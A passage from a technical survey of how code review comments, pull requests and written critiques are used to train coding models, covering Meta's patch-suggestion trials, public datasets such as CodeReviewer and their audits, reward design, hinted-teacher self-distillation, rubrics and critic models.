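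The last two columns of the table also show where the gain came from. Their ratio is the share of comments needing a change for which the tool showed a patch, which was about 50 per cent with GPT-4o, 59 with SmallLSFT and 69 with LargeLSFT. (Maddila and colleagues suspect that the tool showed similar numbers of patches from the two fine-tuned models, which is hard to reconcile with these rates.) Authors were hardly more likely to apply the patches they saw from LargeLSFT than those from SmallLSFT. Most of the improvement between those two models therefore came from showing authors more patches, probably because more patches passed the automatic checks. A model can also learn to pass builds and tests by running them, without review comments, so this part of the gain is weaker evidence for the value of review data.

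### The old function and the in-house one

Some of what the models learned was specific to Meta. In one example, a reviewer asked the author to check whether a dictionary (a table of named values) contained the key `encoder_params`, and to set a value if it did not. All three models produced a working patch, but in different styles, roughly as follows:

```php
// GPT-4o: an old PHP function
if (!array_key_exists('encoder_params', $vision_encoder)) {
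    $vision_encoder['encoder_params'] = $default;
}

// SmallLSFT: the Hack function
if (!C\contains_key($vision_encoder, 'encoder_params')) {
    $vision_encoder['encoder_params'] = $default;
}

// LargeLSFT: Hack's shorter form
$vision_encoder['encoder_params'] =
    $vision_encoder['encoder_params'] ?? $default;
```

PHP is a widely used language for websites, and Hack is a language that the company developed from it. When Facebook (2014), as Meta was then called, released Hack to the public, it had already moved nearly all its PHP code to the new language. Maddila and colleagues describe the old function as outdated and slower than its Hack replacement. They credit LargeLSFT's compact version to the many review comments and patches it had seen. (The compact version also replaces a stored value of null, which the other two leave alone, so it is only equivalent if the value can never be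 null.)

SmallLSFT could have learned `C\contains_key` from ordinary code files, not only from review comments. Before training it on any pairs, the team trained it further on Meta's internal code, which contains a lot of Hack. An earlier Meta paper, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), found that fine-tuning on internal code made a code-completion model 1.4 to 4.1 times better in offline tests. The change from SmallLSFT's version to LargeLSFT's is better evidence of learning from reviews, but it is a single example.

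Local knowledge is useful inside the company. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) fine-tuned small models on the code of two organisations, Apache and Spring. The smallest model became significantly better at completing code for 64 per cent of 136 developers and significantly worse for one. The researchers checked that the benefit came from using the organisation's own code and not just from more training. Public models may also fall behind on changes to Hack, because the public copy is no longer maintained, according to HHVM's reference page for the function *contains_key* (2026).

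In an ordinary PHP project, however, the patch with `C\contains_key` would fail because the function doesn't exist there. PHP code can also fail in a Hack project. HHVM, the program that runs Hack, once ran PHP too, but HHVM's *Ending PHP Support, and The Future Of Hack* (2018) announced the end of PHP support and warned that real PHP code would soon break.

Habits that work everywhere but are unwelcome in some projects are harder to detect than a missing function, which causes an error that someone will notice. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instruction files that popular GitHub projects write for agents. Among files with rules on code review, 7.0 per cent included an instruction to check style and 7.7 per cent included one not to nitpick it. A model trained on reviews from one group would annoy the other. Predictions of which comments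 are worth learning from may not transfer well between projects either. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) found that models trained on one project to predict whether a comment was useful mostly beat simple baselines on other projects, but that none worked well on all of them.

Another option is to write down local conventions and give them to a general model as text. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract a project's conventions automatically, along with where each one applies and any exceptions. On 121 tasks, this raised three models' compliance with project conventions by 7 to 11 per cent relative to no added guidance. About 14 per cent of a sample of the extracted conventions were wrong, but people can read and delete a written rule, which they can't do with something a model learned in training. Meta's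 GPT-4o baseline had no such guide, so its lower score doesn't show that fine-tuning was the only way to get a model to use Hack functions.

### Reviewers who checked the patches

Before releasing its own models, Meta tested whether the tool slowed down reviews. From 17 October to 21 November 2024, it randomly assigned reviews to have either GPT-4o's patches or none. Diffs with patches spent 5.5 per cent longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7 per cent longer looking at those diffs. Differences this large would be unlikely if the patches had no effect (p = 0.029 and p < 0.001, respectively).

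The team withdrew the tool and investigated. Reviews took longer when more patches appeared, even if reviewers only looked at them. Engineers said they felt they had to check any AI patch before accepting a diff, so their comments had created more code for them to review.

In the redesign, the tool still showed patches to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, who could open them. In a second randomised trial, time in review was 0.42 per cent longer with the patches and reviewers' viewing time was 1.24 per cent longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Judging by the p-value of 0.66, the result is still compatible with an increase in viewing time of nearly 7 per cent, so it does not prove that the effect had vanished. But the small estimates fit the explanation that reviewers had given, and authors applied patches at almost the same rate as before.

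Google's V2, by contrast, showed suggestions to reviewers first, though Frömmgen and colleagues do not report how much reviewing time this took. Meta's redesign spares reviewers this work, but it also collects fewer of their judgements on the model's patches, and those judgements could have served as training data. The Information reports that Meta now asks engineers to submit corrections to its coding agent, MetaCode.

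Reviewers' time has become scarcer since the trials. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of coding agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Asking reviewers to also grade a model's patches would take time from the reviews that produce the training data.

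## How much of the public review data can be used

Google and Meta trained on their own engineers' reviews, and Meta could pay people to check the examples. Most other researchers use public reviews from open-source projects on GitHub and Gerrit, another code review platform. Millions of these reviews are free to read, but researchers collecting them can't ask the reviewers what they meant. They rely on rules to decide which comments were requests for a change and which code changes were made in response. Researchers who later read samples of the resulting data rejected between a quarter and a half of the examples.

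### Mining a triplet

Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automating Code Review Activities*, collected reviews of Java code from 2,566 GitHub repositories and six Gerrit installations. Each example is a triplet: a method (a Java function) as the author submitted it, a reviewer's comment, and the method as the author resubmitted it. These are *y*, *c* and *y′* in the notation used so far, except that *y′* is now the next version of the code, which is not always the merged one.

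A program found comments whose lines all fell inside one method and looked for the same method in the code author's next submission. The team tried to keep only changes that the comment had caused, so they dropped comments by the code's own author, methods that stayed the same, and methods with more than one comment, since nobody could tell which comment had led to the revision. Keyword rules removed thanks, approvals, requests for an explanation and remarks such as "same as before". The rules also removed requests for tests, because authors normally add tests outside the method under review. The remaining training examples would therefore contain few requests for tests.

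After removing code authors' own comments, the team had 231,439 triplets, of which they kept 17,194, or 7 per cent. Most of the others were excluded for length, not for the quality of the reviews, as 148,539 triplets contained methods that were too long for the model. Another rule excluded revisions that introduced an uncommon new name, because the model worked with placeholders instead of real names. Even if its code had been in Java, the online shop's pull request would have broken two rules, because the function had two comments and the revision gave it a new name.

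Tufano and colleagues used this small dataset to test directly what a comment adds. They trained one model to predict the revised method from the submitted method alone, and another that also received the comment. With one attempt per method, the model without comments reproduced the human revision exactly in 2.9 per cent of cases, and the model with comments did so in 12.2 per cent. With ten attempts, the figures were 15.8 and 30.7 per cent. The relative advantage shrinks with more attempts, probably because many revisions are common enough for a model to guess. The comparison also slightly overstates the value of the comment's wording, because the second model saw markers around the lines the reviewer had selected, and some of its advantage may come from knowing where to edit.

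*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to nine programming languages. The dataset and the model trained on it are both called CodeReviewer. Each example is a *hunk*, a block of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around it, rather than a whole method. If a later commit in the same pull request changed the lines that a reviewer had commented on, the team assumed that the comment had led to the change. They discarded cases where several comments and revisions were intertwined.

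For a separate task, predicting whether a change needs a comment, they labelled every commented change as suspicious and every uncommented change as correct. The "correct" label is doubtful, since a reviewer may not have looked at the change.

CodeReviewer became the standard public dataset, although its users soon doubted its quality. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT in Automated Code Refinement* (2023) describes another dataset, collected from 2,029 repositories with stricter rules for excluding low-quality reviews.

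### What people found when they read the examples

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024), in *Code Review Automation*, read 2,291 Java examples from the test sets of three tools, including CodeReviewer. They rejected 574, or 25 per cent. In 281 cases they couldn't understand the comment from the material that the model would receive. One such comment read "ah, ok, that would be clearer". Another 182 comments asked for no change, and 16 belonged to different code. (The reasons they list add up to 569.)

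In 74 other cases, the author had changed the code but not to address the comment, contrary to the assumption behind the mining. All of them came from the 964 examples meant for teaching a model to carry out a comment, about 8 per cent of that group. The rate in the full test sets is probably higher. Failures were far more common there, but the team deliberately read about as many of the tools' successes as failures, and a tool is unlikely to succeed when the real edit has nothing to do with the comment.

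In the audit, 132 of the 412 comments from CodeReviewer were rejected, or 32 per cent. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, found a similar share in CodeReviewer's training data. They judged 98 of 270 random comments, or 36 per cent, to be noisy, meaning that the comments asked for no clear change or were hard to understand. Noisy comments are hard to identify consistently. On the first 50 comments, two annotators using the same definitions reached a kappa of only 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

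Liu and colleagues then asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3, to label all 117,739 training comments as valid or noisy. They fine-tuned the CodeReviewer model again on the comments that each had labelled valid. They measured the result with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a generated comment shares with the human one.

| Filter | Comments kept | Valid share of those kept | Valid comments lost | BLEU on valid test comments |
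|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117,739 | 64% | none | 6.17 |
| Llama 3 | 87,872 | 75% | 15% | 6.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 85% | 63% | 6.97 |

(The two middle columns are estimates from the 270 comments that people had labelled.)

The GPT-3.5 filter discarded most of the valid comments along with the noise, but the model still improved. Random samples the same sizes as the filtered sets scored 6.18 and 6.20, so the improvement came from which comments were kept rather than from the smaller amount of data. However, all the scores are low, and two good comments on the same fault may share hardly any words.

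The annotators therefore also rated comments on 100 code changes without knowing which model had written them. Comments from the model trained on all the data averaged 3.44 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.27 for the model trained on data filtered by GPT-3.5. In one case, the human reviewer had asked for a different style of variable name. The model trained on all the data generated "What is the purpose of this line?", while the model trained on filtered data generated a comment with a specific new name in the requested style.

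Part of this gain follows from the definitions, because the filter was meant to remove questions that only sought clarification, and such questions scored low on the rating scale. The annotators also did not check whether the suggestions were correct. A filter like this could easily discard useful questions too, such as the Google reviewer's question about whether a field can become null.

Another option is to rewrite poor comments. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, used a larger Llama model to make CodeReviewer's comments clearer, shorter and more polite. Models trained on the rewritten comments got better at both writing comments and carrying them out, but the rewritten comments all sounded alike. A second version kept the good comments unchanged and used them as examples for rewriting the poor ones, which produced more varied language.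 Rewriting helps when the reviewer's request is clear but badly worded. If the reviewer wrote only "Why do we have this flag?", a rewrite that asks for the flag to be removed adds a request the reviewer didn't make.

### Good comments that the diff cannot explain

*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* argues that cleaning can't fix all of this, because some comments are good but poorly matched to the code change they are paired with. Two reviewers read 383 random pairs from CodeReviewer's training data and judged whether a model that saw only the code change could be expected to write the comment. They decided that it could not for 184 pairs (48 per cent), which they called *misaligned*. In 98 of these the comment proposed no action, and in 25 its meaning was unclear. The other 61 depended on something the code change did not show.

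Suppose that the online shop's function used to return 0 for an unrated product, and a pull request changes this:

```diff
 def average_rating(ratings):
     if not ratings:
-        return 0
+        return None
```

The reviewer writes, "Please keep this as 0, or the product page will crash." The reason is in another file, which the pull request does not touch:

```python
# product_page.py
label = f"{average_rating(ratings):.1f} stars"
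```

This line prints the rating to one decimal place, which raises an error in Python if the rating is `None`. The comment is correct, clear and polite, and it would pass any of the filters described above. But a model that sees only the change to `average_rating` has no information about the product page. In another shop's code, the page might handle `None` properly, and the same change would need no comment. A model trained on the pair can only learn to guess, perhaps by flagging every function that returns `None`.

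The same pair is a good example for a model that revises code in response to comments, since the code and the comment together make it obvious that the author should restore the 0. Whether a pair is misaligned depends on what the model has to predict. The 48 per cent figure applies to predicting *c* from *y*, not to predicting *y′* from *y* and *c*, although many of the vague comments would be useless for that as well. The audits' figures of 25, 36 and 48 per cent likewise differ because the researchers asked increasingly strict questions about the data, not because the data got worse.

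*Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* also tested whether describing these categories to a language model would help it find the bad pairs. The description did not help. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.65 at identifying suitable pairs without the categories and 0.63 with them, while random labels scored 0.55. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) Newer models would probably do better, but a classifier given only the code change also can't check what is in the other files.

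A dataset that stored the whole repository with each comment could rescue this example, but not comments that depend on a private conversation.

### Rewarding a comment for the edit it leads to

A model trained to reproduce human comments also learns their faults. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tried another training target with a system called CoRAL. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on CodeReviewer's comments, then continued training it with reinforcement learning under different rewards.

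One reward measures similarity to the human comment. If *ĉ* is the generated comment and *E* is a program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then

similarity reward = cos(*E*(*ĉ*), *E*(*c*)),

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The other reward ignores the human comment. A second model, *f*, receives the submitted code and the generated comment and writes an edit. CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, then compares the result with the author's real revision:

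edit reward = CrystalBLEU(*f*(*y*, *ĉ*), *y′*).

In both cases, training penalizes the model if it drifts too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise learn to produce meaningless text that scores well.

The reviewer in the shop wrote, "This crashes if a product has no ratings yet." The generated comment "This crashes if a product has no name yet" would probably get a high similarity reward because only one word differs, but it would lead the second model to the wrong edit. "Return early when the list is empty" would lead to the right edit, even though it uses different words.

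With ordinary fine-tuning alone, the median BLEU score against the human comments was 7.05. The similarity reward raised it to 7.68 and the edit reward to 8.67. The edit reward's larger gain is surprising, because BLEU measures closeness to the reviewer's wording and only the similarity reward targeted the reviewer's comment. The reason may be that the real edit shows what the reviewer wanted more reliably than the comment does. The choice of measure also matters, since a variant that used the second model's prediction error instead of CrystalBLEU reached only 7.31.

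The edit reward also has weaknesses. The second model may produce the right edit whatever the comment says, as the 2021 model without comments did in 2.9 per cent of cases, so a useless comment could earn a high reward. Subtracting the score the second model gets with no comment would correct for this, but CoRAL's reward doesn't do this. The reward also treats everything in the revision as something the reviewer should have asked for. If the real revision includes the shop's rounding, a comment that asks for both rounding and a check for empty lists will score higher than one that mentions only the crash.

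### Training on whole pull requests

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, used public pull requests on a much larger scale, to teach a model to edit code across a repository. They collected 16.4 million pull requests and kept 3.05 million, or 18.6 per cent. Of the full collection, 38 per cent failed the requirement for changes to core source code, 25 per cent showed signs of bot activity, and 24.5 per cent had been neither merged nor approved. (Some fell into several of these groups.)

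The bot filter matches usernames that begin or end with "bot" and the names of known automated services, so it can't detect an AI tool that posts from a person's account. Other rules removed pull requests with very short titles or descriptions. To make the final training set of 2.0 million, the team excluded changes to more than five core files and took at most 2,000 pull requests from any repository.

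Each example contains the title, the description, the files before the change and the edit. Developers often write only "Fixes #123" in a description, so the team added the text of the linked issue, which usually explains the problem. The usual format for edits relies on line numbers, which models easily get wrong, so the team rewrote each edit as a search and replacement that quotes the old lines and gives the new ones. A program applied every rewritten edit and discarded any that did not reproduce the final files exactly.

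The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on this data and then fine-tuned it on solved programming tasks. They tested it on two sets of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The table gives the percentage of issues the model resolved on its first attempt.

| Pull request data used before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 17.6 |
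| Conventionally prepared, 17.4 billion tokens | 15.7 | 20.4 |
| New method, Python only, 3.8 billion tokens | 22.3 | 27.8 |
| New method, 12 languages, 17.7 billion tokens | 24.3 | 30.6 |

These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but the rows can be usefully compared because the model and the fine-tuning method were the same. The full dataset added 13 percentage points on both tests. The Python portion alone beat the conventional data with less than a quarter of the tokens. In further tests on Python, leaving out the linked issues lowered the score by about two points, and using the usual edit format lowered it by a little over three. The team excluded the benchmark's own repositories from training, and the model did no better on the test problems that most resembled its training data.

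The gain shows that accepted changes are useful training material once someone has cleaned them and attached the original request. It is little evidence that review comments help, even though the examples contain about two each. The comments come after the edit in each example, and a language model learns to predict text from left to right, so it predicts the edit before it reaches the comments. The team also didn't run a comparison with the comments removed.

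The model may even learn something false from this order, because the edit leads to the final version of the code, while many comments are about an earlier version. Unless a filter removed the comment, the shop's example would show a function that checks for an empty list, followed by a reviewer's complaint that it crashes on one. To learn from the review, the model would need to see the agent's first patch, then the comment, and then the revision.

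## Training on the written criticism itself

A programmer who reads "This fails when the list is empty" knows what to fix, and a language model given the same comment can often fix the code too. But reading the comment doesn't change the model's weights (its parameters), so the model may make the same mistake in the next project. To change the weights, a trainer needs a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model's output and then raise or lower, such as the probability of a particular program. Researchers have used four methods to turn written comments into such a quantity.

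| Route | Use of the comment | What training teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | A model repairs the code with the comment in view | Write the repaired code from the request alone |
| Hinted teacher | The model rescores its own attempt with the comment in view | Choose each token as if the comment were there |
| Rubric | The comment becomes a criterion for judging other attempts | Produce work that meets the criteria |
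| Critic | The comment serves as an example for a second model | Write such comments about an agent's work |

### Imitating the revision

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, tried the revision route on 974 short Python exercises, each with three tests. Their model, CodeGen-Mono, had 6.1 billion parameters and was weak by today's standards. The procedure had five steps:

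1. The model writes 30 programs for each exercise, and the researchers keep the exercises on which all 30 fail.
2. A paid annotator picks one failing program and writes what is wrong with it and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model, trained to make repairs, rewrites the program using this feedback.
4. The tests eliminate any rewritten program that still fails.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model to produce the surviving programs from the exercise's description.

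The final training examples don't contain the feedback, which affects the weights only through the repaired programs.

The annotators produced 195 usable examples, each with a faulty program, written feedback and a human repair. On average, each example cost $23 and took 27 minutes. The repair model was trained on 44 of these and then fixed programs for 78 of 128 other exercises. Fine-tuning on those 78 programs raised the pass rate on 100 unseen exercises from 26 to 36 per cent. Training on the annotators' own repairs gave 33 per cent, too close to 36 to show that the model's repairs were better. Training on the official solutions gave only 22 per cent, and Chen and colleagues suspect this was because those solutions were less like the code the model would naturally write.

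The researchers also checked that the content of the feedback mattered. Before any training in repair, the model fixed 13.8 per cent of the exercises within ten tries when the feedback matched the exercise, and 4.0 per cent when the researchers shuffled the feedback between exercises. When an OpenAI model from 2022 wrote both the feedback and the repairs, the final score was at most 25 per cent. That model sometimes praised faulty code, and current models write much better criticism.

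The tests made the method fairly safe, since a wrong comment would usually lead to a program that failed them. Ordinary pull requests have weaker protection. If none of the online shop's tests used an empty list, the faulty `mean_rating` would pass and so never enter the procedure.

Song and colleagues describe a newer version without a separate repair model. The same model writes a first attempt, then uses the criticism to write a second. Training then makes the model more likely to produce its good second attempts on the first try.

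### The hinted model as teacher

Training a model to imitate a revision doesn't identify which part of its original attempt was wrong. The hinted-teacher method compares each token in that attempt with what the model would likely have produced at that point if the comment had been in its context.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used this method to train Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an agent's attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little information about any one decision. In its example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

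Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the faulty step, such as a reminder listing the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to pick the wrong tool and more likely to pick a valid one. Cursor then trains the model to move towards these new probabilities without the hint, for that step only. It still uses the ordinary reward for the whole attempt.

Cursor publishes no formula, but its description closely resembles a method in Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Let *p*ₜ be the model's probabilities for the next token at position *t* of its attempt, given the request and the attempt so far. Let *q*ₜ be the same model's probabilities when it can also see the comment. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

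L = Σₜ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Training treats *q* as fixed, because otherwise the hinted model could move towards the unhinted one and learn to ignore the comment. Cursor's version would add up the terms for the faulty step only, multiply the sum by some weight, and add the result to the loss from the ordinary reward. Cursor does not publish the weight or the direction of the divergence.

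Suppose the shop's agent has written `return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)` and the comment is "This crashes if a product has no ratings yet." The example below uses invented probabilities and allows only two possible tokens at each position to keep the arithmetic short. At the first and last positions, the alternative is `if`, since Python allows a check for an empty list either before the `return` or at the end of the line.

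| Position | Token written | *p*, without comment | *q*, with comment | ln(*q*/*p*) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the body | `return` | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.83 |
| After `return` | `sum` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| After `len(ratings)` | end of line | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.69 | 0.45 |

The first KL value is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.20) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.80) = 0.83, and the total loss is about 1.3. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. If training could adjust these scores directly, one step of size 1 would lower the probability of `return` from 0.80 to 0.62, lower that of ending the line from 0.90 to 0.85, and leave that of `sum` at 0.90. A real update changes weights that affect every token, so its effects are less isolated. By contrast, in the usual reward-based training, a failed test penalizes every token in the attempt equally, including `sum`.

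Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on programming-contest problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The model solved 48.8 per cent of them, compared with 41.2 per cent under a strong version of the usual reward-based training, and it reached 41.2 per cent with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which are often more reliable than human comments. The advantage grew with model size, presumably because larger models are better at working out their mistakes from feedback.

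As far as Cursor's account goes, its hints do not come from human code reviewers. The company writes "we construct a short hint" without specifying whether the text comes from employees, fixed rules or another model. Its only worked example starts from an automatic error message, but Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication, where no such message exists. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary on the site deeplearning.ai, lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Cursor has not published a comparison with the same training run without hints, so outsiders cannot tell how much the hints helped.

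### Turning comments into a rubric

A comment about one patch can also become a criterion for judging others. A *rubric* is a list of such criteria, usually with weights. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a model to write a new rubric for each programming task. Each criterion has a rule in ordinary language, a target such as a particular function, and a weight. For the shop, a rubric might give 0.6 for handling a product with no ratings, 0.2 for using the reviewer's preferred name and 0.2 for leaving other behaviour alone. The agent's first patch would score 0.2, and the merged version would score 0.8, losing 0.2 for its unrequested rounding.

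Unlike the merge label or the original comment, the rubric can then score attempts that no reviewer has seen. However, adding up the scores reduces the signal to one number per attempt again, which doesn't show which criterion the attempt failed unless training uses the scores separately.

Converting a comment into a rule can also change its meaning. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studies a review tool at the Japanese company GA technologies that extracts rules from human reviewers' comments. The paper compares 12 rules that the tool later cited with the discussions they came from. Of the 56 clauses in these rules, only 2 were explicit in the discussion, 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. One reviewer, for example, had suggested a maximum and minimum length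 for a list of identifiers. The extracted rule added a reason about the overhead of loops and external calls, and two months later the tool cited it to criticise a notification inside a loop.

Some additions may be useful. A model caught the problem in all ten constructed code changes when given the extracted rules and in eight when given the original discussions, though this difference could be due to chance. The tool reads the rules when it reviews code and isn't trained on them, so a bad rule is easy to delete. A model trained with rules like these as a rubric would be harder to correct.

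In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues used a rubric to train an agent. They wrote the rubric themselves, without using review comments. Its four criteria were whether the agent followed a sensible workflow, gained useful information, planned well and avoided errors. At each step of a task, the agent proposed three or five actions, a judge model scored them, and the agent carried out the highest-scoring one. The team kept only attempts whose final patch passed the tests, and fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 of them.

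| Training attempts | Issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0% |
| Selected by tests alone | 36.6% |
| Tests, plus the best of three actions at each step | 39.3% |
| Tests, plus the best of five actions at each step | 42.6% |

At best, the trained agent resolved 30 more issues out of 500 than one trained with tests alone. It also made fewer avoidable errors, such as opening files that don't exist. A rubric is useful for catching these errors because an agent that recovers from them still passes the tests. But the judge also had the correct patch when it scored the actions, so some of the gain may come from steering the agent towards the known answer. The experiment didn't test the rubric without the patch.

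In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 151,837 pieces of work from real users of OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. Each piece ran from a user's message to the point where the agent declared itself finished. Only 6 per cent had a merge label. OpenAI's model o3 labelled every piece for 24 features, including whether the user then corrected the agent, expressed frustration or asked it to undo something. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict these features along with the outcome.

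They then used the trained model to choose among eight attempts at each of 148 benchmark problems. Random choice found a successful attempt 57.9 per cent of the time. A model trained on merge labels alone did no better, at 57.1 per cent, but one trained on merge labels and the 24 features reached 72.1 per cent. Replacing the merge label with a record of whether the agent's code survived into the merged version raised this only to 73.8 per cent. The 24 features therefore mattered much more than the choice of outcome label, but many of them describe the agent's behaviour and not the user's reaction, so the experiment does not show how much the users' corrections contributed. It also records each correction only as a yes or no, which discards what the user wanted changed.

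Wang and colleagues used the scores to select examples for fine-tuning another model, but the benefit was small. The model's success rate rose from 46.6 to 47.8 per cent, or six more problems out of 500. It was 50.4 per cent when they selected work whose code had fully survived.

### A critic beside the agent

Training a critic can leave the coding agent's weights unchanged. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models to comment on an agent's in-progress work. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what the agent has done, names any major errors and gives a sentence or two of general advice for each. It might point out that the agent keeps repeating a failed command, but it is not supposed to supply the code.

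Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the example critiques for 500 training tasks, and the team fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce them. The team then trained the smaller model further on preference pairs. That model wrote ten critiques of the same work, and a judge model picked the best and worst to form each pair.

All six coding agents resolved more issues on SWE-bench Verified when each was paired with its best small critic, with gains of 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The largest gain was for GLM-4.7-Flash, which went from 21.6 to 37.6 per cent. However, an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic had already raised that agent's score to 29.8, so about half the gain did not depend on training with critiques. Part of the gain came from getting the agent to submit a patch. Without a critic, it did so in only 36 per cent of its runs, and the critic setup included a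 reminder to submit before time ran out. Training mattered more for GPT-OSS-120B. The untrained critic lowered its score from 20.4 to 16.8 per cent, while the fully trained one raised it to 34.8.

Gandhi and colleagues also checked the advice in a sample of 132 critiques. Of Claude's critiques, 67 per cent were both correct and specific, compared with 29 per cent of the small model's after the first stage of training. A further 53 per cent of the small model's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18 per cent suggested the wrong steps. The team had removed malformed critiques from the training data but had not checked whether the advice was right. If the training critiques were only as good as Claude's in the sample, about a third of them trained the small model to give wrong or vague advice.

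More specific criticism is not always better for training. When Claude could include exact commands and code in its advice, agents resolved 32 of 50 issues instead of 22, largely because they copied the code. But small critics trained on the detailed advice did slightly worse than those trained on the general advice. The team suggests that a small model can learn to recognise that an agent is stuck more easily than it can learn to write the missing code.

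### Whether real reviewers wrote the criticism

Most of the criticism in these experiments is synthetic, produced by a program or a model. *Steer, Don't Solve* used Claude's critiques. *Sphinx* (2026) likewise trains models to review pull requests, and rewards a review for covering the items on a checklist. Longer reviews can cover more items by accident, so the reward penalizes length.

Training on real reviewers' comments is older and has mostly produced models for code review tasks rather than general coding. Google and Meta trained models to make the changes their engineers requested in review comments, and researchers have used noisy public review datasets to train models to write comments or revise code. Google's customised Gemini is the main 2026 example of a general coding model trained partly on human review comments, but Google has not isolated their effect. *Reward Engineering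 for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software up to December 2025. It sorts the rewards into five types, none of which is for written review comments: test results, test coverage, similarity to a reference, search quality and learned preferences.

User replies are the closest thing to review comments in the newer work on hinted teachers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer, and complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint then serves as the hint. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a judge model that first checks whether a reply contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" gives only a reward, while "you should have checked the file first" also becomes a hint. The researchers added the judge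 because they expected that extracting a hint from every reply would produce poor hints and make training unstable. The users in their experiments were simulated and probably complained more clearly than busy reviewers do.

None of these projects uses a maintainer's comments on an agent's pull request as the hints for that agent. This seems feasible with the review records that GitHub keeps, although an engineer would also need the original request to the agent and a record of its actions, which GitHub may not have. To choose the comments, the engineer could use the same test as the review tool at GA technologies, which drafts a rule only if a model reviewing the same change fails to make the reviewer's point in up to three attempts. The model missed the reviewer's point in 627 of the 974 discussions tested.

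### Precise lessons from imprecise comments

Training on text is meant to provide denser supervision than a merge label, with a separate signal for each token. Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. A small model's average accuracy reached 19.7 per cent when trained with a right-or-wrong reward, 30.6 per cent with a hinted teacher that saw a reference solution, and 35.8 per cent with one that saw a step-by-step correction of the model's own attempt. The exact gaps are uncertain because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers reported each method's best score during training.

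The token-level signals help explain the order. The corrections lowered token probabilities mainly where the reasoning went wrong. The reference solution lowered them almost everywhere, even in correct attempts, because it used different words and a different approach. Using the merged version of a pull request as a hint would probably cause the same problem. It would penalise the agent's choice of name as well as the missing check for an empty list, whereas a comment about the crash would not penalise the name.

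Review comments need to give a reason as well as a location. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) split critiques into a quotation of the faulty step and an explanation of the fault. The quotation showed the model where the error was, but the model relied on the explanation to correct it. On GitHub, these correspond roughly to the line a reviewer selects and the words they write. A comment such as "This looks off" on the right line gives the location but no reason.

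Dense supervision can still be wrong, because the loss has no term for whether the comment is true. For example, the shop's website might never call `mean_rating` for unrated products because another file filters them out. If a reviewer who hasn't seen that file writes the same comment about a crash, every number in the table above stays the same, and training teaches the agent to add a check that this shop doesn't need. If the reviewer writes only "This looks off", the model has to guess what the reviewer meant, and the method turns that guess into equally exact changes at every token.

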